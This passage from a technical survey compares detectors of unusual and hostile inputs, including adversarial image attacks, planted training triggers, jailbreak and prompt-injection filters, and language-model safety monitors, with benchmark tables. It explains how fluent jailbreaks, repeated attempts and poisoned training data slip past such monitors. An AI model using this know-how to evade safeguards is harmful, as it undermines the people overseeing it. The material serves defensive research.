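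Even an attacker who knows nothing about the detector can benefit from trying repeatedly. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. Limiting uploads, or blocking an account after several alarms, may therefore reduce the risk more than a better score would.

### Small changes to an image

Changes too small for a person to notice can alter a classifier's label because their effects add up. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel value rises or falls at random by 8/255, most of the effects cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.017. If an attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, the logit moves by 0.96, about 55 times as far. A detector therefore can't distinguish the attack from harmless noise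 by the size of the pixel changes.

A density model may still assign the altered photograph a lower likelihood, since fine irregular patterns lower the likelihood as sensor noise does. But the attacker only needs an alteration that changes the label, and it doesn't have to be irregular.

The classifier's uncertainty is high if the attack stops as soon as the label changes. With logits of 1, 4 and 4.1 for cat, dog and rabbit, the MSP score is 0.49, compared with 0.064 for the ordinary dog. If the attack continues until the logits are 1, 2 and 8, the score falls to 0.003, and the altered photograph ranks as more normal than the original.

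Lee and colleagues designed their Mahalanobis detector partly for such attacks, and it can detect a photograph whose features fall between those of dogs and those of rabbits. If the features match those of a typical rabbit, no score computed from them can detect the attack. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) combines a density model with the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel, so that the score responds mainly to changes that affect the classifier's answer. The paper reports strong results on benchmarks that include attacked images.

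### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting attacked inputs is closely linked to labeling them correctly. Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier. In this analysis, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε for a photograph x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly.

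Anyone who has such a detector can turn it into a classifier that never rejects. Given an altered photograph x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose the attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The search in step 2 always finds an input that the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the classifier returns the right one.

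For example, suppose a cat photograph is at 0 on a line, a dog photograph is at 10, and the detector accepts only inputs within 1 of either. The detector is robust at distance 8 because moving the cat that far doesn't reach the region labelled "dog", which starts at 9. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 4 of that input, from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and returns "cat". Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

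Step 2 would take far too long with a neural network and real images, so the classifier has no direct practical use. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, so a classifier much more robust than existing ones would be a breakthrough even if it were slow. A claim of a large gain in detection at distance ε therefore implies a comparable gain in classification at ε/2, and deserves as much scepticism as a direct claim of that gain.

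Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of an input it labels differently. The detector also rejects some unaltered photographs, so its accuracy on them can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

To apply the result to published detectors, Tramèr used a simple bound:

accuracy under attack ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate)

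One CIFAR-10 detector, by Raghuram and colleagues, had error rates of at most 20%, 19% and 5% against adaptive attacks of up to 4 units of Euclidean distance. This implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. Lee and colleagues claimed at least 81% accuracy for their detector against changes of up to 20 brightness steps per pixel. This implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 10 steps, where the best known classifier reached 59%. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Their results were implausibly good mainly because most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks.

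Results for defences with mathematically proven robustness closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 steps, and a separate detector had 37% for changes of up to 8 steps.

A designer can apply the same check to a new detector, using current figures for robust classifiers. The check applies only if the specification limits the attack by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it. The check is also of little use for text when the attacker may write anything, because then no ε limits the change.

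### Triggers planted in training

An attacker who can add examples to the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Suppose someone gives the shelter 50 photographs of cats with a small yellow sticker beside them, all labelled "rabbit". The classifier may learn to label photographs with the sticker "rabbit" and still label ordinary photographs correctly, so a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor.

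Strictly speaking, a later photograph with the sticker is in-distribution, because the training data contain others like it. The designer has to define ID by the data the shelter meant to collect. A detector fitted to the data it actually collected may treat the trigger as familiar:

- A density model has seen the sticker, which in any case covers few pixels and so changes the likelihood less than ordinary variation in the background does.
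- The classifier's uncertainty is probably low, because it learned the sticker as strong evidence for one label. Ensemble members trained on the same photographs agree.
- A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 50 finds exactly 50 similar photographs in its store, all supplied by the attacker.

A small number of training examples can make a whole kind of input familiar to a detector. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combined a safety classifier with a Mahalanobis distance to check conversations with language models. It flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the monitor flagged 7.6%.

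The formula for the distance makes such a fall plausible. Suppose 40,000 training examples have a variance of 1 along some direction, and the new inputs lie 100 standard deviations out, so their squared distance along that direction is 10,000. Adding 20 of them to the training data raises the variance to about 6, which reduces the squared distance to about 1,700. This effect helps a developer who wants fewer false alarms, but an attacker who can add training data could also exploit it.

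The designer should therefore fit the detector to examples that the attacker could not have touched, even if there are far fewer of them. This may not be enough if the detector uses the classifier's own features, because training may have made the features of photographs with the sticker similar to those of rabbits. Features from an earlier layer, or from an encoder trained separately on other data, are more likely to represent such a photograph as a cat and a sticker.

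### Hostile text and perplexity

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request it should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. Neither attack has to stay close to an original input, so the attacker can make a much wider range of changes than in attacks on images.

A language model gives a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, based on the tokens before it. The simplest density score for a text of T tokens is its perplexity:

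perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

Some attack programs search for a string of tokens that causes a jailbreak, and the strings often look like gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log probability of 3, and 10 gibberish tokens at 8.5. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only 35, compared with 20 for the ordinary tokens alone, because perplexity is computed from the average over all 100 tokens. A windowed filter computes the perplexity of short stretches and keeps the highest, which here is about 4,900.

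In the main test of *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), both kinds of perplexity filter caught every machine-optimised prompt but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Fluent hostile text lacks the high perplexity that these filters detect. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers Google's models, a perplexity filter will probably work only on attacks that people cannot read as normal language, and one threshold may not suit every topic.

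Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a change within the prompt instead. Their detector uses the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which measures how many continuations seem plausible. It compares each entropy with those in the operator's fixed instructions, using their median and typical spread to compute a standardised value Z_t, and adds up the excess:

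W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

The score is the highest value W reaches. If the standardised values are −0.2, 0.3, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, W takes the values 0, 0.3, 1.3, 2.5 and 3.3. One surprising word has little effect, but a long stretch of raised entropy produces an alarm.

On 1,012 attacks and as many harmless prompts, this score had an AUROC of 88% with LLaMA-2-7B, while perplexity had 46%. Perplexity scored low partly because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the more fluent attacks. The comparison shows that entropy contains information that perplexity doesn't. Some of these attacks were designed to evade a separate safety classifier, but none was designed to keep the entropy steady, so the 88% may not hold against an attacker who adapts to this score.

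### Guardrails that model ordinary safe use

Most guardrails for language models are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text. A newer approach models ordinary safe use and flags departures from it. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3, a guardrail of this kind. T3 uses three text encoders to turn each prompt into three vectors, and for each vector it computes four numbers that describe how it lies among the vectors of safe prompts. From about 40,000 safe prompts, T3 learns which combinations of these 12 numbers are normal.

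The table compares T3 with PolyGuard, a specialised safety classifier. False alarms are the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful texts.

| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, false alarms | PolyGuard, AUROC | PolyGuard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 78.3% | 53.2% |
| AdvBench | 95.8% | 17.3% | 86.7% | 66.5% |
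| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 58.5% | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 80.7% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 87.1% |

T3 detects harmful texts very well when they look unlike the safe collection and poorly when they resemble it. When the safe and harmful texts in a test come from different sources, some of T3's success may come from recognising social media posts, whether or not they are offensive. In a test where both came from one dataset of paired responses, T3 and every other method performed near chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to profanity in the supposedly safe responses. They also report an AUROC of 98% on harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, so the encoders can sometimes help detect attacks that look harmless to a reader.

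A model of safe use can confuse what is new with what is hostile. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) demonstrates this with JailDAM, a detector trained only on harmless images and text. In a simple test, 95% of its alarms were real. When the test included unfamiliar harmless material, such as questions about medical images, only 57% were. The proposed repair also uses hostile examples:

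s(x) = distance to the harmless examples − distance to the hostile examples

This approximates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It raised JailDAM's AUROC from 78.9% to 91.5% in a harder test, and a version based on the protected model's own features reached 98.6%. Like all detectors trained on outliers, the new ones can miss attacks that their training examples don't cover. They failed on attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers added five to ten examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also trains on jailbreak prompts as auxiliary outliers, and keeps learning as new attacks appear.

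A designer can also keep a conventional safety classifier and add an OOD score to its output. Feng and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on data without jailbreaks, allowing false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier alone | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 48.4% | 0.0% |
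| Classifier and perplexity | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Classifier and Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Classifier, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 70.0% | 97.8% |

Density and feature distance both add useful information here. Uncertainty adds little because the five classifiers' outputs are highly correlated, so they rarely disagree about an unfamiliar attack. Even the best combination misses 30% of the jailbreaks, although the attackers did not have to evade it.

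*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) includes an adaptive test. Its detector, MTK, finds a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours and records how their ranking changes from layer to layer of the language model. It learns the normal pattern from harmless prompts alone. MTK averaged an AUROC of 94% over ten standard attacks on Llama2-7B. On another model, Vicuna-7B, it caught 85% of attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. This is stronger evidence than a high score on fixed prompts, but MTK's developers designed those attacks themselves, and a more determined attacker might get more than 15% of them through.

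## Experiments on which detector finds which kind of event

Most published comparisons test detectors on one kind of event, usually new classes. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built the BROAD benchmark to test the same detectors on five kinds. Their 2023 results show how much a detector's rank depends on the kind of event. Later experiments have confirmed some of these results and contradicted others.

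### Five kinds of event in one benchmark

BROAD uses ImageNet as ID data and has twelve OOD datasets. Three contain new classes, two contain adversarially attacked pictures, two contain machine-generated pictures, four contain corrupted pictures, and one contains pictures that each show several known classes. The corruptions are blur, noise, snow and altered brightness, all at the highest of five severity levels. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 scores on two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROC for four of these scores, with the ViT result first. The all-layer Mahalanobis score is the unweighted average of the distances at every layer.

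| Event | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 90.6% / 67.2% | 95.5% / 73.8% | 97.4% / 72.3% | 89.2% / 72.7% |
| Attacks | 58.5% / 61.2% | 59.7% / 59.6% | 74.8% / 68.9% | 85.6% / 71.5% |
| Machine-generated | 64.8% / 55.6% | 65.9% / 57.7% | 69.0% / 55.4% | 72.5% / 60.9% |
| Corruptions | 78.6% / 86.7% | 83.8% / 91.1% | 83.3% / 75.2% | 95.6% / 89.4% |
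| Several known classes | 71.9% / 67.5% | 71.3% / 61.6% | 63.4% / 38.9% | 26.1% / 30.0% |

On the ViT, the all-layer Mahalanobis score is the best of the four on attacks and corruptions and by far the worst on pictures with several known classes. Its AUROC on these pictures is 26.1%, which means that in about 74 of 100 random pairs it rates the ordinary photograph as more anomalous than the OOD picture. Reversing the score's sign would raise the AUROC on these pictures to 73.9%, higher than any of the 17 scores achieved. But it would also reduce the AUROC on corruptions to 4.4%, so neither sign works for both kinds of event.

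Several rankings change on the ResNet-50. Energy overtakes the all-layer Mahalanobis score on corruptions. The last-layer Mahalanobis score has the best average over the five events on the ViT, at 77.6%, but the third-worst on the ResNet-50, at 62.2%. The choice of layer also matters. The Mahalanobis score measured after only the ViT's first block has an AUROC of 7.0% on snow.

The pictures with several known classes come from COCO, a different photograph collection, so a detector might have reacted to the source instead of the extra classes. To check, Guille-Escuret and colleagues assembled 2,000 COCO pictures with only one of the selected classes each. With the ViT, MSP fell from 71.9% to 53.2% on these pictures and energy from 71.3% to 56.7%, so most of their success came from the extra classes. The last-layer Mahalanobis score fell only from 63.4% to 58.3%, which suggests that it mainly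 detected the change of source.

These results partly support the earlier warning about using energy to detect pictures of a dog beside a cat. Energy trails MSP by 6 points on the ResNet-50, but by less than 1 point on the ViT. It does not rank such pictures as more ordinary than single-class ones on either network.

### Differences that the averages hide

BROAD's attacked pictures come from two programs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters a picture in 40 small steps that increase the classifier's error, and AutoAttack combines four attacks. Neither changes a pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used both programs to attack each of the two networks, then tested every set of pictures on both networks.

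| Attack | ViT, energy | ViT, Mahalanobis, all layers | ResNet-50, energy | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, aimed at this network | 25.2% | 78.5% | 18.5% | 86.0% |
| AutoAttack, aimed at this network | 73.5% | 92.3% | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| PGD, aimed at the other network | 63.7% | 80.1% | 59.4% | 46.8% |
| AutoAttack, aimed at the other network | 76.5% | 91.7% | 76.0% | 72.1% |

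When PGD targets the network under test, the energy score ranks most attacked pictures as more normal than clean ones, probably because 40 steps give the wrong label a very high logit, as with the altered dog photograph earlier. The distance score leads on all four attacks with the ViT but on only one with the ResNet-50, where its better average comes entirely from that attack.

There is a similar split within the ResNet-50's average for new classes. On iNaturalist, energy reaches 90.6% and the last-layer Mahalanobis score 63.2%. On ImageNet-O, another collection of new classes, energy falls to 41.8% and the Mahalanobis score rises to 84.5%. ImageNet-O's pictures were selected because a ResNet-50 labelled them with confidence, so energy's poor result reflects that selection more than the difficulty of new classes in general.

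Results on the machine-generated pictures depend heavily on the generator. On the ResNet-50, energy scored 73.1% on pictures from Stable Diffusion and 42.4% on pictures from BigGAN, an older generator trained on ImageNet. The classifier labelled 88.6% of the BigGAN pictures correctly, compared with 74.2% of real photographs. BigGAN apparently produces unusually typical examples of each class, which explains why a detector based on uncertainty ranks them as more normal than real photographs. Both generators are several years old, so these figures are a poor guide to pictures from current ones.

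Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested error detection on the corrupted pictures. The all-layer Mahalanobis score reached 99.1% on the ViT, and they suggest that designers may not have to choose between finding shifts and finding errors. However, their test compares misclassified corrupted pictures with correctly classified clean ones. Because it leaves out correctly classified corrupted pictures, it doesn't penalise a detector for flagging every corrupted picture. For detecting mistakes on clean ImageNet photographs, the same score had an AUROC of 54.9%, compared with 89.2% for MSP. Shin and Kim found an even wider gap for a vision transformer on shifted pictures.

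### Background and meaning in text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared a density score with an uncertainty score on 14 pairs of English datasets. They assume that a text x has semantic features φ_s, which depend on the label y, and background features φ_b, which do not. In a film review, words of praise are semantic and words about film are background. If the two sets of features are independent, Bayes' rule gives

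p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(φ_b) p(y) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels, and a change of background cannot affect a perfect classifier's confidence. The density p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b) contains both terms, so either kind of change affects it, but the background can mask a change in meaning, as it can with photographs.

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the ID texts and used its perplexity as the density score. For the uncertainty score, they fine-tuned the RoBERTa classifier and computed MSP. Two of the pairs test new classes, such as news topics missing from training. The other twelve change the source or style of the text but keep the task. The table shows both new-class pairs and five of the others, with the change in the classifier's accuracy in percentage points.

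| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity, AUROC | MSP, AUROC | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | Not applicable |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 75.4% | 88.8% | Not applicable |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 |
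| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 96.7% | 75.6% | −12.2 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 81.2% | 45.1% | +6.9 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 |

MSP does better on both pairs with new classes, and perplexity does better on eleven of the twelve background shifts. The exception is the pair in the last row, MNLI and RTE, which is not a pure change of background because RTE also uses two labels where MNLI uses three.

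Whether perplexity is the better choice for the background shifts depends on the goal. The classifier trained on SST-2 labels business reviews slightly more accurately than film reviews. Perplexity detects nearly all the business reviews, so an operator who wanted alarms only for wrong labels would get mostly useless ones. Arora and colleagues point out that when a classifier generalises this well, adapting it to the new domain may be more useful than detecting the shift.

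The evidence on changes of background is much broader than the evidence on new classes, which comes from two pairs of datasets. Both scores, the classifier's confidence and the text's probability under a language model, generally failed on a third kind of test, which used examples written to expose a classifier's shortcuts. The classifier was confident because the examples contained the misleading cues, and repeated phrases made some of the texts more probable under the language model.

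A 2026 result fits the same pattern, even though language models have changed greatly since 2021. Switching languages changes the background of a conversation but not whether it is harmful. In Feng and colleagues' Swahili test, perplexity raised false alarms, while an ensemble did not.

### The shape and size of the training data

Even when the unknown events are all new classes, the best detector can vary from one pair of datasets to the next. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, but no detector beat another on all 16.

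Two artificial datasets of points on a plane show why neither family of detectors can always perform best. In both datasets, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule each label every ID test point correctly.

In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from all the training points and from the boundary between the classes. As with the 200 cm pony, the classifier is most confident there, so MSP ranks every OOD point as more normal than every ID point and has an AUROC of 0%. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gives an AUROC of 100%.

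In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, so the classifier is less certain about them than about any ID point, and MSP reaches 100%. The ID points are widely spread, with a few outliers next to the OOD points. An OOD point can therefore be closer to its nearest training example than an ordinary ID point is to its own, so the distance score falls to 32.5%.

The amount of training data also changes the ranking. When Tajwar and colleagues used only 10% of each training set, the Mahalanobis score beat MSP on 7 of the 16 pairs, down from 14 with full training sets, and ODIN on 3, down from 12. They attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. With 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 separate entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. A simpler detector that averages plain squared distances to examples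 of each class beat the Mahalanobis score on 10 pairs in this setting. Comparisons that used full training sets may therefore not hold for a designer with little ID data.

### New classes without a change of source

A dataset of new classes usually comes from different photographers or websites than the ID data, so a detector can succeed by recognising the source. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set that largely avoids this problem. They took the new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 ImageNet classes come, so the new and known classes were collected in the same way. They removed every class above or below a known class in the hierarchy of labels, because a class such as "frozen dessert" may contain pictures of ice cream, which is a known class. They also removed all living things, whose labels overlap inconsistently, and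 new classes that people cannot tell apart from known ones, such as viola and violin. This left 31,807 pictures from 637 classes.

The table below shows average AUROCs for nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns of results compare ordinary ImageNet pictures with pictures of new classes, taken from OpenImage-O (which has a different source) in the first column and ImageNet-OOD in the second. The next column follows the full-spectrum definition, treating drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes (ImageNet-R) as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD. The last column shows error detection on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together.

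| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against renditions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 55.0% |

ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O, but its advantage disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beats MSP by even one point. Every detector is below 50% against renditions. Energy is at 38.9%, which means it gives a drawing of a known animal a higher score than a photograph of an unknown object in about six of ten pairs. A designer who wants to find new objects but accept drawings could not use any of these scores unchanged.

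Energy and ViM responded more strongly to the renditions in ImageNet-R than to ImageNet-OOD pictures at similar distances from ImageNet. Yang and colleagues tested this by dividing both sets into 100 groups according to each picture's distance from the nearest ImageNet picture, measured with a network trained on a separate collection. The results depend on how that network measures distance, but they make it a much less convincing explanation that ImageNet-R simply contains larger changes. In one example, the classifier identified an ostrich with 100% confidence before a simple zoom and 98% after it. Energy ranked the original picture as more normal than nearly all of ImageNet-OOD, and the zoomed one as more normal than 83.7% of it. ViM ranked the zoomed picture as more normal than only 61.6%.

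A small gain in detecting new classes can mislead. Maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points on ImageNet-OOD but trails it by 2.8 points at detecting misclassified images. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores rank images from new classes almost identically. Maximum logit leads on ImageNet-OOD because it ranks misclassified ImageNet images as more normal. This helps if those images count as ID but hurts if the designer wants to catch wrong answers.

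Another experiment used untrained ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. Detectors on these networks still flagged blurred pictures more often than chance and noisy ones less often, while results on ImageNet-OOD stayed near chance, which is 50%. Yang and colleagues consider any result other than 50% a fault, because an untrained network has no in-distribution data. This is too strict for distance-based detectors, because the designer fits their means and covariances to ImageNet features even when the network is untrained. The experiment does show that corruptions change simple image statistics that pass through any network, whereas finding a new class depends on what the network has learned.

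### Newer tests

In 2026, Mondal and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to test 21 detectors on BROAD's attacked, generated and multiple-class pictures and on three other variants of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors.

| Event | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 78.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.7% |
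| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 80.5% | 87.0% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| AutoAttack | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 68.2% | 37.9% |
| PGD | 62.5% | 57.5% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 40.5% |
| BigGAN pictures | 41.4% | 42.4% | 37.9% | 32.9% | 28.8% |
| Stable Diffusion pictures | 69.9% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Several known classes | 70.1% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 41.5% |

Several of BROAD's patterns reappear in this test. MSP is the best of all 21 detectors on pictures that contain several known classes, distance scores do poorly on those pictures, and most detectors rank BigGAN pictures as more normal than photographs. The last-layer Mahalanobis score again beats energy on PGD but not on AutoAttack. The replication is only partial because the test reuses BROAD's data and one of its two types of network.

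The Mahalanobis ensemble failed on corruptions, although it combines several layers and all-layer distances had earlier succeeded on them. This may be because Mondal and colleagues used detectors tuned for new classes and did not retune them for the other events. Anthony and Kamnitsas had found that the best layer weights for one artefact worsened the detection of another. A designer should therefore test the exact weighting before relying on all layers to detect corruptions.

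Mondal and colleagues' detector, PLF, applies a tuned piecewise-linear function to each feature before computing the energy. It averaged 71.2% over eight datasets, compared with 69.0% for plain energy. About two thirds of that gain comes from BigGAN pictures, on which PLF reached 54.0%. PLF has only a small advantage over energy for a designer who does not expect such pictures.

Kozyra and Reinert tested a different approach in 2026 with TASTE, which combines density with the classifier's sensitivity. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted label and p the density of ID inputs. TASTE computes

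L(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here ∇f measures how strongly f changes with each pixel, and Δf is the sum of f's second derivatives. A diffusion model estimates ∇log p, the direction in which the density p rises fastest. L(x) averages zero over ID inputs under mild conditions.

Suppose a model receives two independent standard normal inputs and computes f(x) = x₂ − x₁. The score is then L(x) = x₁ − x₂. If a shift of length 10 raises both inputs equally, L still averages zero. If a shift of the same length raises x₁ and lowers x₂ equally, L averages about 14.1. The log density falls by the same average amount in both cases. Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on this task and found that its error, like the score, was largest when the shift was along the direction in which f changes fastest.

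The next table gives the reported AUROCs on images. For ImageNet, TASTE leaves out Δf, which takes a lot of compute, and combines the most extreme responses over all classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10, attacks | CIFAR-10, corruptions | CIFAR-10, other datasets | ImageNet, attacks | ImageNet, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.8% | 61.2% | 80.3% | 25.4% | 86.6% |
| Energy | 35.5% | 62.6% | 85.2% | 22.4% | 89.7% |
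| Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 58.8% | 81.9% | 67.9% | 92.6% |
| ViM | 55.0% | 60.5% | 81.7% | 37.6% | 94.3% |
| TASTE | 61.4% | 61.9% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 84.9% |

Uncertainty scores fail on attacks even more clearly here than in BROAD, and the Mahalanobis score again does better. On corruptions, the five scores are within four points of each other, so the large differences in BROAD did not appear with this network and dataset. TASTE leads on attacks but trails on the other datasets, and on ImageNet it takes about 124 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for energy.

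TASTE's first place on ImageNet depends on how much weight the attacks get. The published average works out as two thirds attacks and one third other datasets, which gives TASTE 79.9% and the Mahalanobis score 76.1%. With the weights reversed, the Mahalanobis score would lead, 84.4% to 82.4%. A designer who expects few attacks has reason to recalculate the average with a lower weight for them.

### Matching detectors to events

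The table below collects the results for the three families, including those from earlier sections. Percentages are AUROC unless the cell says otherwise. The labels describe the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the detector. "Strong" means that several studies agree, "moderate" that one broad study supports the entry or that several agree only in direction, and "weak" that the evidence comes from one narrow test or is conflicting.

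| Event | Density | Uncertainty | Distance | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor corruption | Low likelihood: 100% on noise, 20% on blur. SITN: 85% on average. Moderate | 79–91% on ImageNet, about 62% on CIFAR-10. Moderate | 31–96%, depending on layers and weights. Weak | Bomatter and colleagues; Guille-Escuret and colleagues; Mondal and colleagues; Kozyra and Reinert |
| Change of setting or style | 68–99% on text. Moderate | 45–86% on text, 81–87% on renditions. Moderate | 61–88% on renditions. Weak | Arora and colleagues; Mondal and colleagues |
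| New class, different source | Low likelihood: 10–100%. SITN: 67–100%. Moderate | 85–99% on ImageNet. Strong | 63–100%, highest on a ViT. Moderate | Bomatter and colleagues; Guille-Escuret and colleagues; *ImageNet-OOD* |
| New class, similar images | Typicality flags about 20% of batches. Weak | 76–80%. Strong | 50–77% on convolutional networks. Strong | *ImageNet-OOD*; Mondal and colleagues |
| Several known classes | No direct test | 62–72%. Moderate | 26–65%. Moderate | Guille-Escuret and colleagues; Mondal and colleagues |
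| Machine-generated picture | No direct test | BigGAN: 41–55%. Stable Diffusion: 70–77%. Moderate | BigGAN: 28–54%. Stable Diffusion: 66–91%. Moderate | Guille-Escuret and colleagues; Mondal and colleagues |
| Small changes by an attacker | 61–79% for scores that use diffusion models. Weak | 19–85%, lowest when the attack raises confidence. Strong | 38–92%, usually above chance. Moderate | Guille-Escuret and colleagues; Kozyra and Reinert |
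| Hostile text | Finds gibberish but misses much fluent text. Strong | An ensemble adds 2 points to the detection rate. Weak | Adds 18 points, but flags unfamiliar languages. Weak | Alshaalan and Rodrigues; Feng and colleagues |

The row for new classes from a different source leaves out ImageNet-O because of how its creators chose the pictures. The attacks tested did not adapt to the detector, so the detection figures for them are upper limits.

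MSP is the best simple choice for pictures with several known classes, and neither MSP nor energy is safe against attacks on pixels. The advice for other events is less clear. On convolutional networks, uncertainty scores are usually the best of the three families at detecting new classes that resemble the training images, but with an AUROC of 80% they still miss many. For corruptions, the type of fault and the network matter more than the family.

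### How far the results carry over

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs, and much of it from networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The text experiments cover classifying short English passages and moderating conversations. A designer working with radar, machine vibrations or hospital records can use the reasoning behind the table, but its numbers may not hold for those kinds of data.

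The choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. Mondal and colleagues tested 12 detectors on new classes, with ImageNet as ID data. ASH-S did best on a ResNet-50, with an FPR@95 of 34.7%, but on the vision transformer ViT-B-16 its FPR@95 was 99.5%, worse than random flagging. ASH-S also failed on ConvNeXt-B in Guglielmo and Masana's tests. All 13 networks in the ImageNet-OOD experiments were convolutional, so the poor results for distance scores in those experiments may not apply to transformers. In BROAD, the last-layer Mahalanobis score detected new classes very well on transformers.

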